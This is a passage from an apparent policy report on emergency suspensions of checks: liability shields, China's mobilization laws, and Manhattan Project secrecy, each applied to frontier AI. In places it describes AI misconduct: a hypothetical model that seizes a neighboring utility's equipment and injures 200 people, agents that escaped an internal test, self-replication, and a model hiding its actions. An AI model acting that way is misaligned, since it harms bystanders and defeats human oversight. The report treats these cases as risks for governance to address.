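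The Court also allowed a temporary exception for national security. A government may order the general retention of records when it faces a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must last only as long as strictly necessary, though the government can extend it if the threat persists. A court or independent body must be able to review the order and issue a binding decision. An AI law could likewise let an intelligence agency skip a test for a fixed period if judges with security clearance agreed.

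France's experience suggests that requiring a government to renew a measure regularly may not end it. In April 2021 the country's highest administrative court accepted that France faced a threat serious enough to justify retention, and since then prime ministers have ordered companies to keep records for a year at a time and renewed the order. The government now has to justify the measure every year, and opponents can challenge each new decision, but companies are still keeping the records.

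## Liability shields granted in emergencies

When a government asks a company for help in a crisis, the company usually wants to know who will pay if the help injures someone. Legislatures have often responded with a liability shield, a law that stops people from suing a company for harm its product or conduct causes. Liability should survive an emergency better than most checks, because a court can hear a claim for damages years later. A shield removes that advantage, because even after it expires, people usually can't sue over what the company did while the shield was in force.

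### What a lawsuit can do

The threat of damages gives an AI developer a financial reason to test a model before releasing it. A lawsuit can also reveal what a developer knew, because each side can demand the other's internal documents before trial. Minnesota's case against the tobacco companies, which ended in 1998, made millions of pages of their records public. Someone injured by an AI agent could demand the developer's test results and any warnings from its staff, though many cases settle before the documents become public.

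Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, since a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most $500 million. A shield that capped damages at $500 million would reduce that expected payment to $500,000. For misaligned AI, the information that lawsuits reveal about small failures may therefore matter more than the damages.

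### Five shields

| Law | Crisis | Protection | Money for victims | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Cold War push for private nuclear power | Caps total liability for a nuclear accident | Insurance and an industry pool, about $16 billion in all | Originally 1967, now 2065 |
| SAFETY Act, 2002 | September 11 attacks | Caps damages over approved anti-terrorism technology | The seller's insurance | None |
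| PREP Act, 2005 | Fear of a bird-flu pandemic | Bars most suits over vaccines, drugs and devices used in a health emergency | A federal compensation program | None for the Act; each declaration has an end date |
| FISA Amendments Act, 2008 | Surveillance after September 11 | Ended suits against phone companies that had helped | None | None for the immunity |
| Defense Production Act (DPA), 1950 | Korean War | Bars damages and penalties for obeying an order | None | None since 2003 |

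The Price-Anderson Act dealt with nuclear power, which private insurers couldn't fully cover. A government study in 1957 estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Act capped liability at $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million. Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years but has since extended it to 2065.

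However, the shield's terms became stricter for the industry. Since 1975, every reactor operator has had to contribute after a serious accident at any plant, which gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety. The public now bears less of the cost than it did in 1957, though Higgs would point to the Act's survival.

Under the SAFETY Act, the Department of Homeland Security approves a technology in advance and decides how much insurance the seller must carry. If the department later declares an attack an act of terrorism, victims can't recover more than that amount from the seller. MGM Resorts invoked the Act in 2018, after a gunman firing from its Las Vegas hotel killed dozens of concertgoers. It based its claim on an approval held by a security contractor at the concert. MGM settled for up to $800 million before a court decided whether the shield applied.

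### What happened to COVID-19 claims

The PREP Act's liability shield takes effect when the health secretary issues a declaration. *Defending the Producers* (Class and Greenspoon, 2020) points out that the March 2020 declaration for COVID-19 covered any device used to treat, diagnose or prevent the disease. People can still sue over willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone, but they need unusually strong evidence.

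The declaration originally ran until October 2024. The health department extended it first to the end of 2024 and then to December 31, 2029, so the shield is set to last more than six years beyond the end of the public health emergency in May 2023.

While a declaration is in effect, people injured by a covered product generally have to apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023). By February 2023 the program had received 11,252 COVID-19 claims and paid none of them.

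*Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), from HRSA, the federal agency that runs the program, shows some progress. By June 1, 2026, people had filed 14,152 COVID-19 claims. The program had decided 7,407 and paid 60, less than 1% of those decided. Another 45 claimants were eligible but still waiting to learn how much they would get.

A low payment rate doesn't show that the program treats people unfairly, since an illness that follows a vaccination may have another cause. But about three-quarters of the denials were for missing medical records or a missed deadline. Claimants have only one year from receiving the product to file, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Of the claims it decided on the medical evidence, the program found about 7% eligible.

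Some successful claimants got very little. HRSA (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious nerve disorder, after a 2009 swine flu vaccine. A similar one-year deadline for claims would be particularly unfair to people harmed by AI, because a misaligned model could behave well for more than a year before causing harm.

### The lawsuits against AT&T

Phone companies helped the National Security Agency run the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance program. The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, and the next month the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied documents about a secret room in San Francisco where he said the company copied internet traffic for the agency. In July 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the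 case.

Two years later, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which required judges to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had been assured in writing that the program was lawful and authorized by the president. Judges had to dismiss the suit even if the assurance was wrong. The judge dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar suits in June 2009, an appeals court upheld the main dismissals in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012. The customers got no compensation, and no trial established what AT&T had done.

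Supporters of the immunity, including the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the companies had acted in good faith and might refuse lawful requests later if Congress left them exposed to lawsuits. But fear of liability can also lead companies to refuse unlawful requests. Another phone company, Qwest, reportedly refused to hand over call records because its lawyers doubted that the request was legal. The 2008 Act gave companies that later found themselves in Qwest's position reason to think that cooperating was safer than refusing.

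The immunity has also outlasted Section 702, the surveillance power that Congress created in the same Act. Section 702 expired in 2026, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

### When a model supplied under a rated order causes harm

The DPA's liability shield has never been applied to AI. Under the U.S. Code, a company can't be made to pay damages or penalties for anything it does or fails to do as a direct or indirect result of obeying a DPA order. The protection holds even if a court later finds the order invalid, so the company has less reason to challenge a doubtful order before obeying it.

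The Defense Production Act's liability shield used to expire with most of the Act unless Congress renewed them. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* show that Congress exempted the shield from the sunset clause in 2003. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that the shield stayed in force when most of the Act's powers lapsed on September 30, 2025.

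Suppose a cyberattack blacks out several states and the Department of Energy places a rated order for a frontier model to help restore the grid. The developer cuts its testing short to deliver within a week. Without being told to, the model then takes control of a neighboring utility's equipment and causes a fire that injures 200 people. Filling the order also makes the developer late with a product it had promised to a bank.

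The bank would almost certainly lose a suit over the delay. In 1976 an appeals court held that the shield protected McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered planes late to Eastern Air Lines because military orders for the Vietnam War came first.

The injured residents have a better chance. In 1984 a federal judge reviewing a settlement between Vietnam veterans and the makers of Agent Orange, a toxic defoliant, thought the shield probably did not cover injury claims. He reasoned that Congress would have said so if it had wanted to change injury law that much. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). Class and Greenspoon, who defend companies in such cases, argue that the shield should cover injuries because the text contains no exception for them.

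Although the statute's wording favors the developer, the 1984 opinion mostly favors the residents. The judge did accept that the shield might match the "increased risk to employees or users posed by speeded-up production". The developer could argue that rushed testing created that risk, but the residents injured in the fire were neither its employees nor users of the model.

The developer could also rely on two defenses that courts created for government contractors. One comes from *Yearsley* (1940), in which a company building dikes for the government washed away part of a family's land. The company was not liable because the government had validly authorized the work. But a contractor that exceeds its authority loses this protection, and the residents would argue that nobody authorized the model to take over another utility's equipment.

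The other defense comes from *Boyle* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outward against the water. A contractor is not liable if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The defense fails when the government buys a standard product without considering the feature that turns out to be defective. It would also be harder to use in the federal courts that cover California, some of which have limited it to military equipment.

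These conditions could reward the wrong behavior. A developer that removed safeguards to a federal agency's exact specifications would have a stronger defense than one that sold its ordinary model. The duty to disclose also covers only dangers the developer knows about, so a developer could reduce what it must disclose by testing less.

The other four shields probably wouldn't help the developer:

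- The SAFETY Act would apply only if Homeland Security had approved the model beforehand and then declared the cyberattack an act of terrorism.
- The PREP Act covers medical products, so it might protect an AI system for diagnosing a pandemic disease but not one that runs a power grid.
- The Price-Anderson Act would apply if the model caused an accident at a nuclear plant. The developer would then share the operator's protection, and victims would have the industry's fund to draw on.
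- The 2008 surveillance immunity covers companies that help intelligence agencies.

The residents could try suing the government instead, but federal law generally bars claims over officials' policy choices, and deciding to use an unfinished model in a blackout is probably such a choice. If the developer's shield also covered injuries, the 200 people could have nobody to sue. The Supreme Court held in *Hercules* that the DPA gives companies "immunity, not indemnity", so the government doesn't have to reimburse a company that loses or settles. An agency can promise reimbursement under a separate 1958 law for unusually dangerous defense work. That law applies only during a declared national emergency, but this is rarely an obstacle because dozens of emergencies are in force.

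A state attorney general might also act against the developer. The DPA shield covers "penalties", so the developer could argue that California can't fine it for a disclosure failure that the order required. The text doesn't mention injunctions, so a state could still seek one, and might get the test records that way.

### Proposals for AI companies

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a liability shield for AI developers in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act. The shield would apply outside emergencies too, but it would cover only errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it for a client. A patient could still sue a doctor who relied on an AI product's mistaken diagnosis, but usually not the developer.

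To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the model's training data, tests and limits. It would also have to publish the instructions and principles that shape the model's behavior, except for trade secrets unrelated to safety. This could help people notice misalignment by letting them compare what the developer intended with what the model does.

Reckless developers would get no protection. A developer could also lose protection by failing to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new flaw, but only for harm that the delay caused. As in *Boyle*, the duty depends on what the company finds, so it gives companies more reason to disclose known flaws than to look for new ones.

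The RISE Act was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. It will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

Later bills have mostly avoided outright immunity. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would override state laws on how companies develop models, but not laws that apply to everyone (Haug Partners, *AI Regulation in Development*, 2026). Ordinary negligence claims and public nuisance suits like the one Florida filed against OpenAI that month would therefore probably survive. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

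Senate negotiators went further in a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. After winning both chambers in November, Democrats were preparing more liability legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). A general liability shield for AI companies now looks unlikely to pass in ordinary times, but a crisis could quickly change that, as September 11 did for anti-terrorism technology.

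In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such a narrow shield could reveal failures that companies would otherwise hide. Federal agencies can't waive private lawsuits or state penalties on their own, so most of the liability that serves as a check on AI companies would remain.

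### Would companies help without a shield?

Defenders of shields say that companies will avoid dangerous but necessary work if a single lawsuit could ruin them. Congress protected the makers of certain vaccines because it feared that lawsuits would cause shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The fear had some basis, because in 1976 insurers refused to cover the makers of a new swine flu vaccine, and the vaccination campaign stalled until Congress acted.

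Congress let people injured by the swine flu vaccine sue the federal government, which could then recover money from a manufacturer that had been negligent. This arrangement gave the companies the protection they needed to take part, while still giving them a reason to be careful.

The argument is weaker when the government can compel a company to help. A developer that faces prison for refusing a rated order doesn't need a liability shield as an incentive to comply. It can fairly object to paying for a decision that officials forced on it, but that is a reason for the government to pay the victims, not to deny them compensation.

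Insurance could preserve some of the incentive to prevent accidents. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident can demand tests and charge a careless developer more. No insurer could cover the worst AI disasters, but an industry can share part of such a risk, as nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. The liability shield could also be conditional on the developer completing a short safety test, disclosing the dangers it finds and keeping its records for a later investigation.

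The liability shield in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has become unreliable. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods, with several lapses. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)).

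The current extension ends on December 11, 2026. In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to renew the protections until 2035, according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On December 8, House leaders introduced a spending bill that would briefly extend the law again.

Companies are still sharing threat information. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group for such sharing, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He also wants the law updated for AI, for instance to cover attempts to copy a model by training another on its answers.

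His account counts against the strongest claim, that companies won't cooperate without a secure shield. It doesn't show that they would cooperate with no shield, since the protection kept returning and one Senate bill would have covered the first lapse retroactively. Sharing a warning about a hacker is also much less risky than supplying an untested model. But companies kept helping even though they had to go back to Congress for renewal, and Congress asks less of companies that rely on the DPA's shield.

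## China's mobilization, intelligence and emergency laws

Chinese officials who want an AI company's help in a crisis can use laws that require it to help, while American officials have to persuade the company or stretch an older statute that Congress wrote for steel and aluminum. The practical importance of the Chinese laws is disputed, partly because the Communist Party could make heavy demands on companies before the laws existed.

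### Mobilizing a company for war

The National Defense Mobilization Law dates from 2010. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates when the full Congress isn't meeting, passed the law's first revision on August 28, 2026, effective October 1. Mobilization means preparing for a rapid shift to wartime and turning "economic and social strength into national defense capabilities", as translated in China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

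The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, printed the text of China's National Defense Mobilization Law, which takes effect on October 1, 2026 (*《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行*, 2026). The cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, ask the Standing Committee for a general or partial mobilization. If it agrees, the president issues the order. A threat to the country's security or "development interests" is enough, even if the country is not at war. When the threat is direct and can't wait, the cabinet and the commission may act before the vote if they report to the Standing Committee at the same time. The measures should end by the same procedure once the threat has passed, but the law sets no date by which they must be voted on again.

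During a mobilization, companies that supply technology, data or software for military research and production would have to serve those needs first. That could leave an AI developer with too few chips for safety tests, as an American rated order could.

The April 2026 draft, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), also lets governments from the county level up requisition facilities, equipment, premises and other materials when official stocks run short. A data center and its chips easily fit that description, though the Standing Committee changed some of the draft's wording before passing the law. A model's weights fit it less well because they aren't physical, but whoever takes over the servers may get the weights too. Under the draft, the government has to return requisitioned property after use and pay fair compensation for direct losses. According to 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修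 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), the final law adds expropriation, which transfers ownership to the state.

The cabinet and the commission could also impose special measures, such as taking control of telecom companies and information networks. The 2010 law already included that power, according to Chinascope's *Xinhua*. The revision requires these measures to meet a standard of "necessity, reasonableness, and timeliness", according to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026). Under the April draft, if a company refused to cooperate, officials would set a deadline, then force it to comply and possibly fine it.

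Article 8 of the revised National Defense Mobilization Law directs the state to develop mobilization forces in "emerging fields" without naming any. In an interview with China's military press, *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026), Xu Kui of the National Defense University lists AI as one of these fields. Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law adds that mobilization now extends to data and the allocation of computing power. If the state ordered computing power reallocated, it could decide which AI models get trained.

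### The other laws

| Law | What it can require of an AI company | Who decides | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Law, revised 2020 | Give up equipment, premises and other property for mobilization | The Standing Committee decides on mobilization | Compensation for direct losses |
| National Intelligence Law, 2017 | Help with intelligence work and keep it secret | Intelligence agencies | A right to report abuses to the authorities |
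| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | Give the police and security agencies technical help; accept limits on network traffic in a major incident | The agencies; the cabinet for network limits | An ordinary administrative appeal, in principle |
| Data Security Law, 2021 | Hand over data for national security or a criminal investigation | The police and security agencies | An approval procedure inside the government |
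| Emergency Response Law, revised 2024 | Give up equipment and sites in a disaster, epidemic or other emergency | Governments from the county level up | Return of the property and fair compensation |

The intelligence law is the best known of these laws abroad because of Article 7, which requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work". It applies even when no emergency has been declared. Intelligence agencies may ask for "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", as Du and Yu (2020) summarize it in *China Laws Portal*. The law does not require the agencies to get a judge's approval first, and the police can detain someone for up to 15 days for obstructing them.

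Officials presenting the revision of the Emergency Response Law in December 2021 admitted that the old law did not protect the rights of organizations and individuals clearly enough and that those rights easily suffered in practice, according to the National People's Congress's *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明* (2024). Under the revised law, officials who have several possible measures should prefer the one that best protects people's rights.

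### Do the laws give the state anything new?

Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs a Taiwanese security organization, said the revised mobilization law was "essentially giving them a blank check", because the authorities could take over any company operating in China if they thought it necessary. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* quotes him and the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, which concluded that expropriation gives the state broader control over companies and that the revision could let Beijing invoke the law without a war.

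But much of this was already law. Article 51 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) allowed the state to "expropriate or requisition" property for mobilization. The phrase "development interests" also brings the mobilization law into line with that earlier law. The Library of Congress (2010) noted that a mobilization committee could already issue directives to businesses.

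The 2017 intelligence law also had precedents. According to WireScreen, Article 77 of the 2015 National Security Law already obliged companies to help the security agencies. CCAS's *China-National Intelligence Law* identifies the Counterespionage Law of 2014 as the closest parallel. *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, a Canadian intelligence service publication, concludes that the 2017 law "codifies existing practice and adds significant new principles".

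The argument that the laws codify old powers is the stronger one, but it offers little reassurance. If the party could already demand almost anything from a company, a narrower statute would not have protected the company either. A determined executive could cite the phrase "in accordance with the law" in Article 7 to resist an improper request, but would need an independent court to enforce it, and Chinese courts answer to the party.

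The revised mobilization law probably changes the state's ability to use its powers more than the powers themselves. China has about 70% of the world's capacity to make drones, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that its industry could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs. Domino Theory reports that the main reason was the difficulty of mobilizing civilian companies. A Beijing defense think tank complained in an article that resources are only potential if officials can't quickly identify and organize them. The revision is meant to fix this with surveys of companies' resources, plans for using them, and regular drills.

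A government that has counted its AI chips for war could use those surveys to find them if it decided to stop a dangerous training run. Barnett's plan for restraining AI needs that kind of information, but Beijing would be very unlikely to show a foreign inspector a military inventory.

The revision also shows that China can set a law aside without an emergency. In October 2021, the National People's Congress' *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People’s Congress on Temporarily* (2021) temporarily adjusted parts of the mobilization law so that the government could try out a new division of work between civilian and military bodies. The old provisions never came back, and nearly five years later the revision wrote the new arrangements into the law. This was a planned reform, not a crisis measure, so it is weak evidence for Higgs's ratchet. But the Standing Committee could suspend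 a law on AI in the same way.

### What happened when officials called on technology companies

The COVID-19 pandemic offers better evidence than the statutes of how Chinese technology companies respond in an emergency. In February 2020, Alibaba's affiliate Ant and its rival Tencent began helping local governments run "health codes", phone apps that gave each user a green, yellow or red code. People with a red code generally had to stay at home. Within weeks, governments were using the apps to control movement in much of the country. Local governments could not have built such a system so fast without the companies, which already had most of the population as users.

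In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou gave red health codes to bank customers trying to travel there to protest over frozen deposits. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials. A related national app that recorded people's travel closed that December, when the government abandoned its zero-COVID policy. Higgs might have predicted that officials would misuse an emergency system for something unrelated to disease, but part of the system did end with the crisis.

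Companies have sometimes resisted the government in ordinary times. For years, Ant and Tencent withheld most of their loan customers' data from a credit bureau backed by the central bank. They could do so because they were rich, popular and hard to replace. Their position weakened after regulators stopped Ant's stock market listing in November 2020.

The Chinese state can act against a company within days. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on June 30, 2021, although regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, announced a security review and stopped Didi from signing up new users. Didi paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in 2022. The ban on new users lasted 18 months, until January 2023, compared with 18 days for the American controls on Anthropic's Fable 5.

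These cases suggest that a large company can delay or bargain while officials are divided or have other priorities, but not for long once the leadership wants something badly. If China's leaders thought they were losing an AI race, a frontier developer would have little chance of refusing to help.

### Plans for an AI emergency

China's leaders have also started to treat AI as a possible cause of emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

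Chinese emergency management has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee known as TC260 applied them to generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend constant automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They cover secret tampering with a model and cyberattacks that use AI. In a separate, non-binding safety framework, TC260 tells developers to "prevent loss of control", which is close to the concern about misaligned AI.

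Zhang and colleagues think the first two phases need more substance. They propose that regulators require frontier developers to adopt safety policies that state in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for, what result would cross a threshold, and what they would then do. A developer that found its model could copy itself to other computers without help would already have promised, for example, to lock down the weights and delay release until it had better safeguards. They compare this approach to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

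Seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess models before release. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" that could stop further development or release. These promises are voluntary, and outsiders can't easily check them. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication but hasn't published the results.

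The proposal resembles Ackerman's advice to set limits while everyone is calm. It is a good proposal, but it has the same weakness. A threshold that a developer set for itself would not bind a general who wanted the model during a war, unless the law also prevented mobilization from overriding it.

The Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued in 2023, give regulators a binding power to suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. But the Measures apply only to services for the public in China, not to models that a developer is still training or uses only internally. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, so an identical incident in Shanghai would not have involved a service that the Measures cover.

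A legal power to stop an AI system also works only if someone is able to stop it. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm from around the world and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. For AI agents, what was missing was mostly the technical means to stop them, while for many other harms it was legal authority.

### Which Chinese checks would weaken in a crisis?

Before a company offers the Chinese public a model that could influence opinion, it has to register the model and pass a security assessment. The assessment covers dozens of risks, including discrimination and unreliable answers, and whether the model upholds "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues write that China's rules mostly target content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

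The content part of this check would almost certainly get stricter in a war. Under the April draft, officials would have to tighten their management of media platforms during mobilization and punish violations. A company whose chatbot gave an answer about the fighting that officials found unacceptable would quickly face punishment.

Tests for deception or loss of control would have much less protection. Most are voluntary, so officials could prevent them without waiving any rule, by setting a deadline that left no time for them. Agencies could also shorten the registration process without going to the legislature, because they wrote the Interim Measures and can amend them. A model built only for the army would not need to register, much as a purely military system is exempt from the EU's AI Act.

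Data rules would probably make it harder for companies to send data abroad and easier for the state to collect it. The revised mobilization law lets mobilization offices gather information directly from companies when the usual statistical channels don't provide it. Export controls on AI technology would presumably tighten as well, which could reduce the danger from openly published models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and a wartime ban on doing so would leave fewer groups with access to a dangerous one, although the army might be among them.

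### How China compares with the United States

The Standing Committee normally has to vote before China can mobilize, whereas an American president can act alone. China's legal requirement is stricter, but the vote is a weak check in practice because the party controls the Standing Committee. Chinese mobilization also doesn't have to be renewed every year, unlike American emergencies.

The two countries differ much more in court review. American courts offer little help against an export-control order, but Anthropic persuaded Judge Lin to strike down one of the Pentagon's designations while the country was at war. China's Administrative Litigation Law bars suits over acts of state in national defense. The April draft would also pause lawsuits and administrative appeals that can't proceed normally because of a mobilization order. A company could ask for compensation later, but it would struggle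 to stop the order itself.

Whether a Chinese measure is public depends on which law officials use. The president has to issue a mobilization order publicly, and Didi learned of its security review at the same time as the public. An intelligence request is secret, and Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires the company to keep it secret. The American government can be secretive too, but its June letter to Anthropic soon reached the press, and the company openly criticized the order.

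Secrecy would matter most if a mobilized model behaved strangely. The revised mobilization law forbids anyone to disclose state secrets, "work secrets" or commercial secrets learned during mobilization. An engineer who noticed the model hiding its actions could tell a superior, who might take the warning seriously because China's leaders do not want to lose control of an AI system. But a superior under orders to deliver the model by the end of the month might ignore the warning, and the engineer could not safely take it to a newspaper, a court or an independent legislator.

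## The atomic bomb, hidden from Congress and then placed under civilian control

American officials also hid the purpose of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from almost all the members of Congress who voted to fund it. The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the Second World War, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history. Within a year of the war's end, Congress passed a law that took the program away from the Army.

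Calls for an AI Manhattan Project draw on the bomb's secret wartime development. The later move to civilian control is the fullest test so far of whether suspended checks return, because the project had operated without several of them and Congress had to decide which to restore.

### How the money got through Congress

At first the project used money that Congress had voted for the Army's engineers. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* explains that this worked while the budget was modest. By early 1944, officials expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, so President Roosevelt told them to brief the leaders of both parties.

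On February 18, 1944, War Secretary Henry Stimson went to the office of the House speaker, Sam Rayburn, with General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office. They told Rayburn and two other House leaders what the project had cost, how destructive the bomb was likely to be and how it might help win the war. Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators in June. All seven legislators promised to support the project and keep it secret.

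The leaders hid the money in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, puts the sum at $800 million. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of what was in the bill. One of the four senators, Elmer Thomas, wrote in a memoir that he had never heard of fission before the briefing.

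The seven leaders consented to the project, so the executive was not acting entirely alone. But they were in no position to examine it. They heard only from its supporters, and Edmondson found that an official had told one senator not to let even his staff know where he was going.

### Truman and Engel ask questions

Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war spending. In June 1943 his staff asked about a plant near Pasco, Washington, where the project was preparing to make plutonium, and Stimson telephoned him. According to a transcript in the blog post *Truman* (2005), Stimson said the plant was "part of a very important secret development" that only two or three men in the world knew about, and Truman replied, "Well, all right then."

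Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson recalled in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that Truman's committee also decided at one point to visit the site, and that the War Department refused. Truman learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off. He paid for his own trips to military sites to look for waste, and he became suspicious of the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the Army wouldn't let him in. Patterson told Stimson in February 1945 that about 120,000 people worked at the project's sites and that members of Congress were hearing a good deal about it from their constituents.

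On February 24, Engel and two colleagues met Patterson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Patterson told them that he did not know what the project was either, although he had been asking Congress to pay for it. Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. He had leverage because the House was due to debate its funding four days later.

Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would "satisfy him for the time being". In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves says he and Stimson spent most of an afternoon on a letter to deal with Engel's threat to denounce the project in Congress. Stimson and another Republican, John Taber, then persuaded Engel to drop his objections in return for a visit.

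In May 1945, Engel, Taber and three other members of the Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge with Groves as their guide. They came back ready to support the budget. Groves later wrote that the visitors had even asked whether he needed more money, but Edmondson warns that some of Groves's claims should be treated with caution.

Engel, one stubborn legislator, won an inspection that a Senate committee had failed to get. But he was looking for waste, and nobody had invited him to consider whether the country should build the weapon or how to use it. Less than three months after his visit, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

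### Compartmentalization and its costs

The project kept secrets mainly through compartmentalization, in which each person knows only what their part of the work requires. The historian Alex Wellerstein studies this system in *Restricted Data*. According to a roundtable on the book from RJISSF, a forum on international security, he describes secrecy as a set of practices that end in "some people knowing things, and other people not".

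Groves's staff organized employees into small teams and barred them from discussing one another's work. They split up blueprints and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that nobody could work out what a plant was for. Managers at one Oak Ridge plant gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making. Groves also restricted what Congress could learn, on the principle that nobody should have access to information "solely by virtue of his commission or official position".

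A June 1943 agreement specified what the Chicago laboratory could tell Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and who could pass it on. Many scientists hated this compartmentalization. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because two related facts had been "in a different compartment". Groves thought compartmentalization made people more efficient by stopping them from pursuing their curiosity.

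Szilard's figure is hard to check, and he had quarreled with Groves for years. The physicist James Franck is a better witness because he conceded that the Army had to be strict about secrecy but still thought it had wasted talent and precious time. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, J. Robert Oppenheimer took a middle course in 1943 as director of Los Alamos. Scientists inside the fence could talk to each other fairly freely, while the Army restricted their contact with everyone else.

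Compartmentalization also created a danger at Oak Ridge. The staff who purified uranium there did not know that keeping too much of it together, especially in water, could start a chain reaction. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a visiting colleague from Los Alamos noticed the problem. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it, but an officer first had to decide whether the plant's engineers could hear about it. The engineers then redesigned parts of the plant.

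A classified AI program could have a similar problem. Suppose one team sees a model behave oddly in a cyberattack test, and another sees it give misleading answers about its own work. Each team might dismiss its observation as a glitch, but someone who knew about both would suspect the model was misaligned.

The secrecy worked much better against Congress than against the Soviet Union. By February 1943, a year before Rayburn's briefing, American counterintelligence agents knew that the Soviets were getting information from the project's laboratory in Berkeley. At Los Alamos, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass, gave the Soviets much more, and the project's security agents did not find out until after the war.

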